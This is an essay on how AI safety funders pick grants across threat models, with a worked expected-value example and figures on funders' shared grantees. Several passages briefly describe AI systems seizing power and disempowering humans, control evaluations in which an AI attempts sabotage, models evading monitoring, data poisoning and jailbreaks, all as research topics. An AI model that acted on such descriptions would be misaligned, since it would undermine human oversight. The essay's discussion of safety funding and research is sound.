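# AI Safety Grants That Serve Many Threat Models, and Whether They Hide Disagreement Among Funders

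## Threat models, funders and grants that serve several threat models

Private donors, along with a few governments and companies, give money for AI safety work to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The money pays for research, training, think tanks and advocacy. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

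AI safety funders agree that the danger is serious, but not all agree on what it is. Some expect AI systems to escape human control, while others worry more about what people will do with them, and these concerns can call for different grants. Yet much of the money goes to work that looks useful either way, such as testing models or training researchers. This may be a sensible response to uncertainty, but it may also let funders avoid debating their disagreement.

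### Four threat models

A threat model is an account of how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, including who or what does the harm and by what steps. The term comes from computer security, where it describes who might attack a system and how. *Threat Models (AI)*, by Dougherty and Pfau, defines it as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It also gives a stricter definition from the safety researcher Rohin Shah, which requires explanations of how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. The steps help funders choose between grants because each one is a place to intervene. For example, "a terrorist group will use a chatbot to design a virus" describes steps that a grant could try to prevent, whereas "AI could go badly" is too vague to favor one grant over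 another.

Loss of control is the threat model in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and nobody can stop them. The *Threat Model Literature Review* gives the usual sequence. Developers build systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems make and carry out plans, and take actions that increase their power, which eventually disempowers humans. People fail to prevent this because the technical problem is hard and they cannot coordinate well enough. One grant that depends on this threat model is the $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, announced in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution will do alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A donor who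 mainly fears the owners of AI has much less reason to fund this, since a system that faithfully does what its owner wants gives no protection against that owner.

Misuse is the threat model in which people use AI to do great harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, named AI systems that help develop extremely powerful biological weapons as one of the extreme risks in its *Request for proposals* on AI governance. In 2026, its biosecurity team used a message in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* to invite grant applications that fit this threat model, for protective equipment and clean air to stop a pathogen from spreading. The team gave rapid advances in AI and biotechnology as its reason for hurrying. Respirators also help in a natural pandemic, and they would help against a rogue AI that chose a virus as its weapon, but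 these grants do nothing to prevent a coup.

Power concentration is the threat model in which a company, government or small group uses AI to gain unchecked power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, and AI that does their jobs removes that check. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a paper that presents AI-enabled coups as a new threat model and suggests possible remedies. A grant for that research is worth making only if the funder thinks somebody might attempt such a coup. Coups could be classed as misuse, but the suspects differ. A funder who fears terrorists may want governments and leading companies to control the dangerous systems, while a funder who fears coups wants to watch those same groups.

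Gradual disempowerment is the threat model in which people lose influence step by step without any takeover. Firms and governments hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and people's labour and consent matter a little less each time. No AI system misbehaves, so a test for dangerous behaviour would find nothing. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a related threat, in which AI brings a series of harms, such as disinformation and more concentrated wealth and power, that worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. Bales argues that this is plausible but does not claim that it is inevitable. The closest matching grants are for "post-AGI governance", which EA Funds includes in the remit of its new AI fund. Such a grant might support research on how people can keep a say in a society that no longer needs their work.

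Other lists divide the risks differently. Open Philanthropy's call listed misaligned AI, weapons, and a burst of technological progress so fast that it destabilises institutions and the balance of power between countries. The third risk fits none of the four neatly. A funder's risk ranking is the order, or the weights, it gives to the threat models it recognises. The ranking alone does not determine its portfolio, because the funder may judge that money can do least about the danger it fears most.

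### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic adviser and grantmaker in AI safety. It now advises many donors, but it has worked most closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Good Ventures remains the main source of the money it directs.

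The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants through panels of evaluators, and most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Tallinn and Moskovitz as donors who fund research into whether advanced AI systems could threaten humanity. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and agreed to help evaluate SFF grants in 2026, described its recent rounds as covering technical safety, policy, and "maintaining freedom and fairness through the AI transition". The last phrase seems to refer to power concentration, but it could also cover gradual disempowerment.

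Other funders direct donors' money to projects. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors on where to give and runs its own funds. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, pools money from several donors and quickly funds urgent opportunities. EA Funds runs pooled funds for donors of any size. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good. It recently closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, and opened a successor. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for new projects, most of them aimed at catastrophic risks from AI.

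The Future of Life Institute, a California non-profit, campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave it $1 million about a decade ago. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. A $7.5 million contribution from OpenAI brought the fund's total support to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Single projects usually get between £50,000 and £1 million. Alignment research is aimed at loss of control, so the fund's threat model is set in advance.

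Donors from AI companies are the newest group and may become the richest. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the price of the company's stock-market debut, though many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient Giving, Longview and a few similar advisers are likely to be well placed to receive the part that does. The article also reports a worry about groupthink, with critics predicting that industry donors will favour charities that suit the industry. Most of the money has not yet moved. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and that Longview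 has donated to its publisher, which gives some idea of how small this field is.

### Grants that need no choice among threats

A threat-model-agnostic grant is one that its backers justify as useful under many threat models, so that the funder need not choose among them. Four kinds come up again and again:

- Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, which people use to judge how dangerous it is. Whatever one fears, the argument goes, one needs to know what the systems are capable of. In a separate call for work on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy quoted the International AI Safety Report 2025 on the policy problem that arises when companies deploy models faster than anyone can evaluate their risks.
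- Compute governance is policy that acts on the chips and data centres used to build and run AI. Rogue systems, terrorists and would-be dictators all need computing power, and chips are physical objects that somebody can count.
- Field-building means grants that bring people into AI safety work through courses, fellowships and career support. People can change subject when the danger turns out to lie elsewhere. As 80,000 Hours points out, many of the people who staffed the new government AI safety institutes had built up their experience in fellowships and research programmes that ran on grants.
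- Policy talent means people who understand AI and work in or near government. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, argued in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that philanthropy can pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the same people. They would be useful whichever danger the regulation addressed.

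AI companies support at least one of these kinds of grant as readily as philanthropists do. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the AI Safety Fund, which pools more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners, partly to pay for independent, standardised evaluations.

Open Philanthropy's governance call invited all four kinds and was agnostic about threat models. Applicants had to offer a plausible strategy for reducing "global catastrophic risks from transformative AI", a phrase that covers every threat model, and the listed criteria did not require them to say which one they had in mind. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which covered technical work, gave the question more attention by referring applicants to a section on the threat models their research might address.

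The definition depends on a grant's justification, but work can truthfully be described as useful under every threat model and still be a poor use of the next dollar under one of them. The labels are also broad. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen and a test of whether it deceives its developers are both evaluations, and a funder could want one badly and care very little about the other.

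### Three ways to agree on a grant

Suppose two funders both back the same evaluations group. There are at least three explanations:

1. They agree about the world. Their risk rankings are the same, or near enough.
2. They rank the threats differently, and the grant is the best available on both rankings.
3. Neither has asked what would separate them.

If anything separates the funders, it is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change what a person would fund. One candidate is how likely AI systems are to resist correction. All three explanations lead to the same grant, so the grant can't help distinguish them, but other evidence can.

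If the funders agree about the world, their rankings will match once they write them down, and so will their grants for single threats. Both will want to back something like Resolution, or neither will. If new evidence makes misuse look worse, both will move money in the same direction. In that case agnosticism makes no difference, because the funders could have justified the evaluations grant by the threat they both fear most.

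When a grant ranks first for both funders, the evidence looks different. The two funders agree on evaluations but disagree about protective equipment or coup research. Each can name its second choice, and those choices differ. They would probably also argue over details, with the funder who fears misuse pushing for tests of weapons knowledge and the funder who fears loss of control pushing for tests of deception. It would be slightly suspicious if an evaluations grant pleased both funders without any discussion of what to test.

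If neither has asked, there may be no ranking on record. The case for the grant will consist of sentences that would fit any threat, and nobody will be able to say what finding would end the funding. Disagreement then tends to surface late and suddenly, when a proposal clearly helps with one danger and worsens another. Some working habits in the field fit this description. 80,000 Hours writes that AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants, more than on calculations of cost-effectiveness. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This is weak evidence, because a grantmaker can have a clear ranking in mind without writing it down, and funders have other reasons to decide quickly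 when staff time limits their giving. But people who decide quickly and talk to one another leave few of the written records an outsider would need.

Funders can reasonably leave a crux unresolved if the answer would not change the grant, since working it out takes staff time. But they have to think about the question at least roughly to know that the answer would not matter.

Two funding practices make all of these signs harder to interpret. First, funders divide grants by size, so different portfolios do not prove different rankings. Open Philanthropy told applicants that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders, including SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview. Second, funders share proposals. Open Philanthropy sent applications, with the applicants' permission, to more than 20 other philanthropists. Those donors declined most of what it recommended,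 so they were not simply copying it, but when two of them funded the same grantee, it may have been because Open Philanthropy had sent both of them the application.

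## When funders with opposite risk rankings should choose the same grants

Two funders who fear different dangers can both be right to back the same project. An example with invented numbers shows when this is so, and how small a change would mean they should back different projects.

### A worked example

Suppose that exactly one of three threats is real (loss of control, misuse or power concentration) and nobody knows which. A specialised grant, such as alignment research or protective equipment, does 10 units of good per dollar if its threat is real and none otherwise. A general (threat-model-agnostic) grant does 5 units per dollar whichever threat is real. Funder A assigns a 45% chance to loss of control, 35% to misuse and 20% to power concentration. Funder B has the reverse ranking, with 20%, 35% and 45%.

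To value a grant, a funder multiplies the good it would do under each threat by the chance of that threat, then adds the results. Funder A values a grant against loss of control at 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, while Funder B values the same grant at 2.

| Grant | If loss of control is real | If misuse is real | If power concentration is real | Value to A | Value to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
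| Against loss of control | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Against misuse | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Against power concentration | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4.5 |
| More state control over AI | 8 | 2 | −6 | 3.1 | −0.4 |

Both funders choose the general grant despite their opposite rankings, since the best specialised grant is worth only 4.5 to either of them. With these numbers, the general grant is the better choice unless a funder gives one threat more than a 50% chance. A funder who gave loss of control a 60% chance would value grants against it at 6 and should specialise.

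If the general grant is worth 4 instead of 5 and nothing else changes, A moves its money to loss of control and B moves its money to power concentration, though neither has changed its mind about any danger. Their agreement depended on the estimate of how broadly useful the general grant is, which is really three estimates, one per threat. For example, the general grant might pay for evaluations, which could do little against power concentration because knowing what a system can do doesn't stop its owner from using it. If the grant is worth 5 under each of the other two threats but 1 under power concentration, A values it at 4.2 and B at 3.2, so both should specialise.

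Some grants help under some threats but do harm under another, which is a sign reversal. Suppose a grant that helps a government control who may train powerful systems does 8 units of good if loss of control is the real threat and 2 if misuse is. If power concentration is the real threat, it does 6 units of harm, because it strengthens a body that might seize power. A values this grant at 3.1 and would fund it after running out of better options. B values it at −0.4 and wouldn't fund it with any budget. B's estimate is only slightly negative, though. With misuse held at 35%, the grant's value reaches zero when the chance of power concentration is about 42%. Grants like this divide funders more than specialised grants do. B thinks A's spending on loss of control does some good, though less than the money could do elsewhere, but B thinks this grant does damage. The closest real case is compute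 governance.

### Larger budgets

In the example so far, every dollar given to general grants does the same amount of good, but the best general grants run out. Suppose the first dollar is worth 5 and the value falls by 0.1 for each million dollars that anyone gives. After $5 million, the next dollar is worth 4.5, the same as in a specialised grant.

If A and B have $2 million each, all of it goes to general grants and their portfolios are identical. If they have $10 million each, they put a combined $5 million into general grants and the other $15 million into the different specialised grants they each prefer. If they split the general grants equally and specialised grants don't run out, three-quarters of each portfolio is now different. At $50 million each, 95% is different. Larger budgets should therefore make the disagreement visible, and AI safety budgets have grown a great deal. If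 large funders with different rankings keep buying the same things, then either general grants can absorb far more money than the example assumes, or the rankings are closer than they look, or the funders aren't comparing marginal value.

Two complications make that test less reliable. If A gives first and uses up the good general grants, B will spend its whole budget on specialised ones, and the two portfolios won't overlap even though both funders valued the general grants equally. The best specialised grants also run out. Once A's money has pushed the value of grants against loss of control down to 3.5, and B's money has done the same for power concentration, both funders will start to make grants against misuse. They would then have good reason to choose the same grants again.

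### What it is worth to settle the crux

The value of information is the most that someone should pay to learn a fact before making a choice. Suppose that A in the example has $10 million and that a study could establish with certainty which threat is real. Without the study, A buys general grants and does 50 million units of good. With it, each remaining dollar goes to the right specialised grant and does 10 units of good rather than 5, so A could spend up to $5 million, half the budget, on the study and still do at least 50 million units.

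Real studies are less conclusive than that. If the study only raises the leading threat to 60%, whichever it is, each remaining dollar achieves 6 units and the limit drops to a sixth of the budget. If the study has an even chance of doing that and otherwise changes nothing, the limit is one-eleventh of the budget. A study that leaves every threat at 50% or below is worth nothing for this decision, because A would still buy the general grant.

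These figures are upper limits on what the answer is worth, and research may not settle some of the questions in time to affect the decision. But the limits are high compared with the cost of a few researchers, and the result would help B as much as A, since after a conclusive study both would fund the same specialised grant. That also gives each of them a reason to wait for the other to pay. Some general grants may also provide part of the answer. An evaluation that looks for signs of AI systems resisting correction gives a funder some evidence about how likely loss of control is, provided the funder asked for that evaluation and reads the result.

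### Worldview diversification and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote the fullest defence of spreading money under this kind of uncertainty. His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour helping the global poor, another helping farm animals, and another preventing global catastrophes. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

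Karnofsky starts with the case against dividing money among worldviews. Open Philanthropy's estimates implied that campaigns to free hens from cages did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best malaria charity if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens don't suffer in a way that matters. With a gap that large, even a small chance that hens matter that much would seem to justify giving the hen campaigns all the money. He also accepts that philanthropists should aim for the highest expected good rather than avoid risk, because a philanthropist who accomplishes nothing suffers no penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy.

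Karnofsky's answer depends on diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk, he guessed that giving ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. Putting a tenth of the money into each does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best one does 2 × 5 = 10. On these assumptions, spreading the money does more good until the best worldview is nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky says that the argument fails when the grants under one worldview are orders of magnitude better, and that it does not suit a donor of $100 a year, or even $100,000, or anyone highly confident in one cause.

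He adds two other reasons. First, he imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. He thinks they would agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should put some into everyone's causes, because this would reduce what the rich person could achieve by perhaps half but help the others far more. The second reason is option value. A funder with experienced staff in several causes can move quickly when its best guess changes.

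This supports buying several kinds of specialised grant, but it doesn't directly support buying general ones. In the worked example, a funder who splits each dollar equally among the three specialised grants does 3.3 units of good whichever threat is real, while the general grant does 5. If the estimate of 5 is right, the general grant is the better hedge. But outsiders can see from the split how much went to each threat, which they can't see from a general grant. Even diversified funders may not write their weights down. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that Open Philanthropy had not yet thoroughly thought through and recorded which worldviews it found most compelling or how it weighed them.

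The argument also fits some disagreements better than others. People who disagree about the moral worth of hens may never settle the question, so it makes sense for them to agree to share resources. Disagreements about which AI threats are real are mostly about facts, so evidence could in principle settle them, and the case for funding research to do so is stronger.

Karnofsky's earlier essay, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to start, bears more directly on general grants. It contrasts two methods. Sequence thinking means making a best guess at each step of one model and accepting the result, as in the worked example. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, such as a cost estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighing the conclusions. It also limits how much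 any uncertain perspective can count, however high the stakes it implies. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

The cap makes a large difference here. Suppose someone convinces A that loss of control would be so much worse than the other threats that grants against it are worth 1,000 rather than 10. If A uses a single model, the value of those grants rises to 450 and A funds nothing else. A cluster thinker gives the argument some weight but may keep funding general grants if most other perspectives favour them. They may never arrive at figures like 45%, 35% and 20%. Karnofsky says that people often reach a decision this way without settling their beliefs about anything except what to do.

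This would make cluster thinking a convenient excuse for a funder that didn't want to state its ranking, and Karnofsky saw part of the problem. He wrote that sequence thinking is better for discussion, because it sets out assumptions that other people can attack, and that the world needs more of it. GiveWell's cost estimates had probably helped more by making staff clarify and debate their views than by ranking charities. He used sequence thinking to investigate and cluster thinking to make the final choice. A funder that did the same would have explicit weights on file and might then overrule them. Overruling them is justified only if the weights are fragile, meaning that more information would probably change them. If A's 45% would stay the same after another year of study, there is little reason to cap it.

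### Agreement on the grant without agreement on the reason

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) defined an incompletely theorised agreement as one in which people agree on a result and on a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. For example, different people can support a law to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might contain a medicine.

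In one of his cases, which resembles the problem of ranking risks, the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences set by how well they deterred crime, but there was too little evidence to predict the effect of each change in a sentence. The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had handed down in the past. AI safety grantmakers who rely on the results of similar past grants are doing something comparable.

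Sunstein lists several advantages. People with little time can reach decisions, colleagues can show respect for one another's deepest commitments, and those who lose a case do not have their whole outlook rejected. The law can also change as opinions do. But he warns that agreement does not guarantee a good outcome. The sentencing commissioners, for example, may have carried forward old judgements that came from ignorance or prejudice.

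Funders are less like judges than this suggests. Judges on a panel have to decide the case in front of them, and Sunstein thinks courts should be wary of grand theories partly because nobody elected the judges to impose one. He sees no such taboo in democratic politics, where movements have openly argued from first principles. Two separate foundations can fund different things without reaching a joint decision. So the main advantage of agreeing on a grant without agreeing on the reasons applies inside a single organisation, or when a project needs several funders at once, and much less to independent funders who happen to make the same grant.

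*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes participants in a legal dispute who disagree about an abstraction and so move to something more particular, where they can agree. Funders of general grants often agree on the abstraction ("evaluations are useful") but agree less once they have to say which tests they want. Sunstein's lectures also describe this pattern, in which legislators who can't agree on a standard tell an agency to make its rules "feasible" or "reasonable", and people who weren't party to the agreement decide what those words require. Similarly, a funder that pays for evaluations without saying which ones leaves that choice to the grantee.

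Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, could work with those who worry about far more powerful future systems. The two groups could share projects, such as norms for publishing research that others might misuse, and keep their different reasons. Stix and Maas set two conditions for this cooperation, that the disagreement looks intractable and that a shared practical problem needs urgent action. They supported their case with two historical examples. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept a high level of consensus on concrete goals and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty, whereas nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to shape policy.

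Stix and Maas's argument is strongest for policy advocacy, because politicians may treat a divided community as a set of interest groups and ignore it. A funder paying for a training programme has no such audience. In the worked example, "intractable" in the first condition can mean that no affordable study would raise any threat above 50%. They concede that the dispute might not be intractable, and that a hasty agreement on one policy could cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. They regard these agreements as a stopgap and warn that the parties may not know what would end their cooperation. This warning applies to A and B, whose agreement ends when the general grant drops below 4.5, a figure neither would know without calculating it.

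### Trades between funders

Sometimes funders should choose the same grant even though each would prefer something else. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) analyzes similar cases among people whose values conflict, and defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, so their gifts would roughly cancel out. Both also like Oxfam and would rather it receive the $2,000, so they agree to redirect the money there.

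Ord notes that the deal still works when the two donors disagree about how effective the charities are. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each values the pair of gifts the same as $500 to their own side. Each should then take the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

The same reasoning applies to A and B in the version where the general grant is worth 4 and they split. A counts 4.5 units from A's dollar against loss of control and 2 from B's dollar against power concentration, for a total of 6.5. If both had bought the general grant, each would count 8. Each does slightly better by specialising whatever the other does, yet each would prefer that both buy the general grant. A deal would therefore lower the value at which they should both choose the general grant from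 4.5 to 3.5. Below that, their best joint choice is the grant against misuse, though neither fears misuse most. Both value it at 3.5, so two dollars spent on it make 7, which is still more than 6.5.

A deal between two funders is more valuable when each thinks the other's preferred grant is harmful. If both fund their preferred grants, each undoes part of the other's work. A general grant that neither would have chosen alone can then be better by both funders' standards.

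The obstacle to moral trade is trust, and Ord separates two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other party does what it promised, which is fairly easy to establish when funders publish their grants. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done it anyway, which Ord thinks is much harder to establish. If A would have funded the general grant regardless, B's promise didn't change what A funded. A can only persuade B that it did by saying how it ranks the threats and what it would fund otherwise, and A has some incentive to exaggerate. So moral trade can justify identical portfolios only if the funders have told each other what they disagree about.

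### Suspicious convergence

Effective altruists use the phrase "suspicious convergence" for the claim that one option happens to be best for two quite different goals. An option that is good for one goal is often fairly good for another, but the best option for each tends to differ. Maximizing one measure usually means sacrificing some of the other, and when there are many candidates, the top two will usually differ by chance alone. A decathlete runs and throws better than almost anybody, but specialists hold the world records. The claim is less surprising when there are few options, when the two goals are closely correlated, or when one option is far ahead of the rest.

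The suspicion is strongest when a funder's beliefs change but their choices don't. A funder who once feared loss of control, now fears power concentration, and still backs exactly the same fellowships for new reasons is probably defending a habit. The fellowships may still be a good use of money, but the funder's reasons for backing them deserve less weight.

A defender of general grants can answer that they never claimed these grants were the best option against any particular threat. In the worked example, if misuse is real, the grant against misuse does twice as much good as the general grant. The general grant comes first only because the funder doesn't know which threat is real, so its ranking is no coincidence. This reply is sound for A and B, but it stops working as a funder grows more confident. Someone who gives loss of control an 80% chance should value grants against it at 8 and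 has no good reason to settle for a general grant at 5, so the choice of a general grant needs explaining when a confident funder makes it.

### The optimiser's curse

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, be disappointed, because they have probably overestimated that option's value. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose a funder considers ten general grants, each really worth 4 units per dollar, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or too low. The chance that at least one grant looks worth 5 is about 99.9%. The funder will choose that grant over a specialised one worth 4.5, losing half a unit per dollar while believing it gained half a unit. GiveWell similarly argues that in long chains of reasoning, missing steps and overestimated probabilities usually make a plan look better than it is. In the worked example,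 reducing the general grant's estimated value by just over 10% is enough to make the funders choose different grants.

Estimates for specialised grants are uncertain too, and the curse also applies to them, so what matters is which estimates are worse. Suppose the funder's figure for each grant under each threat is typically off by 20%. The specialised grant involves one such figure, and A's total for it is typically off by 0.9. The general grant involves three, and if their errors are independent they partly cancel, so A's total is typically off by only about 0.6 and is the safer estimate. But if one mistake affects all three figures, for example because the funder overrates how much attention companies pay to evaluations, the errors don't cancel and the typical error is 1. Funders have some protection against this if they judged the grant separately for each threat, using different evidence,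 but not if they applied one good impression of the grantee to all three.

### Benefits that are hard to refute

It is easier to show that a specialised grant has failed than that a general one has. Protective equipment either stops a pathogen or it doesn't, and if the danger turns out to be a coup, everyone can see that the equipment didn't help. Few events could disprove the claim that a fellowship will be useful whatever happens. General grants therefore have an advantage in the funding process, one that has little to do with their value, because a critic can always point to a scenario in which a specialised grant is worthless and can't easily do the same for a general one.

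Stix and Maas describe the corresponding failure in policy. Two groups might agree on a certification scheme with named safety tests, which is a real agreement, or they might agree only that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas call the second result a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because it produces no action and makes it harder for people to discuss their differences openly. They recommend keeping any such agreement tied to concrete policies or outputs.

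A claim that is hard to refute may still be true, and many useful things, such as schools and libraries, have diffuse benefits. Funders also can't wait for proof that a general grant worked, because the catastrophe it guards against may never come. But a funder can make the claim easier to test, without narrowing the grant, by writing down a separate figure for each threat and what would lower it. For example, it might value evaluations at 5 against loss of control, and lower that figure if two years pass without any company delaying a release because of one. It might also value them at 5 against misuse, and lower that figure if open models make the tested safeguards irrelevant. Critics could then dispute those figures. A funder that can't supply them doesn't know whether the grant is worth 5 or 4, and at 4, A and B would have funded different grants unless they had made a deal.

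## How far the main funders' portfolios overlap

Public records show which organisations AI safety funders support and often how much they give. The records rarely show why, but the largest funder has explained why it prefers general grants.

### Coefficient Giving's stated reasons

In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance and policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in a post that the organization was very unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were most worrying (his examples were loss of control and concentration of power), how soon the worst could happen and what would help. He said most of its AI funding had therefore gone to developing talent and to basic research, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions".

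No other large funder seems to have stated the case for threat-model-agnostic grants so plainly. Muehlhauser's statement fits the worked example, in which a funder that gives no threat more than a 50% chance should choose the general grant. But only one of his four doubts is about how the risks rank. A funder sure that loss of control was the main danger could still be unsure how soon it would come or what would prevent it, and so have good reason to fund research and training first. His statement therefore doesn't show how evenly Open Philanthropy weighted the threats.

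In 2025, Open Philanthropy sorted its AI grants into three categories, which Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sets out with examples:

- Visibility means helping society see what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. The examples include Cybench and LAB-Bench, which are tests of hacking and biology skills, public data on AI trends from the research group Epoch AI, and data on AI investment and chips from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
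- Safeguards are technical and policy protections. They include Redwood Research's methods for keeping safety measures effective even when an AI system tries to defeat them, Theorem's tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, and work on chips and model security at RAND and the Center for New American Security, two think tanks.
- Capacity means people and institutions. Examples are scholarships, the research training programme MATS, and BlueDot Impact, whose courses had trained more than 4,500 people.

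These categories describe what a grant does, and each can include grants against any threat. The safeguards category, for example, includes Redwood's work, which is aimed at loss of control, and RAND's work on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which matters most to a funder worried about theft by a foreign state or a criminal group. A funder could therefore publish exact totals for all three categories without revealing how it ranks the risks.

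In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, and gave two motivations for choosing them. The first was to make AI agents safe when they are close to human ability and companies deploy them widely. The second was to find methods that would still work on superintelligent systems, since oversight that relies on an AI being unable to outsmart people would fail. Applicants might have to connect their proposals to these motivations. Both concern AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, so the call covered two stages of one threat model, loss of control.

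Some of the 21 areas also help against other threats. Open Philanthropy (2025) gave two reasons for research on unlearning, which means making a model forget something. A developer might remove knowledge of virology so that the model can't help someone build a biological weapon, or knowledge of how companies monitor AI agents so that the model can't evade the monitoring. Open Philanthropy also listed three reasons to treat a model as untrustworthy in a control evaluation, a test in which one team makes an AI attempt sabotage and another tries to stop it. The model might have developed bad goals in training, somebody might have poisoned its training data, or an attacker might have slipped instructions into the text it reads.

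Open Philanthropy then said that it was "most interested in misalignment" among these threats, and that this changes how researchers should run the test. Defenders only have to catch a misaligned AI before it completes its sabotage, which is much easier than blocking every malicious instruction. In the area on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules), Open Philanthropy preferred research on accidental misbehaviour over misbehaviour that a user requests. A funder mainly worried about terrorists would have had the opposite preference. A funder can therefore state its priorities within a broadly useful programme.

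### Counting shared grantees

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how far AI safety funders' portfolios overlap, so the estimate here comes from comparing public grant lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the recipient and amount of each of 88 grants, which total $34.33 million. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in that round. The comparison involves looking for these grantees among those that other funders have named.

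The records for other funders are worse. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a grantmaking platform, counts 232 Coefficient Giving grants in 2025, worth $409 million. That total combines public lists from a fund for advanced AI ($324.3 million) and a fund for catastrophic risks in general ($85.0 million). The lists are incomplete, because Coefficient Giving later said that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building alone, more than the AI fund's whole list shows. Manifund also runs Trace, a database of about $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, but warns that AI assigned most of its cause labels and that some totals are guesses. Only 9% of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million appears as individual grants.

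Within those limits, six grantees on SFF's list clearly had another large funder:

| Grantee | SFF's 2025 recommendation | Part that depends on matching gifts | Other funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $22,000 | Coefficient Giving (grants to RAND) |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $756,000 | $696,000 | Coefficient Giving |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $400,000 | None | Astralis Foundation |
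| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $336,000 | $36,000 | Astralis Foundation |
| MATS | $289,000 | None | Coefficient Giving |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $206,000 | Coefficient Giving, through Resolution |

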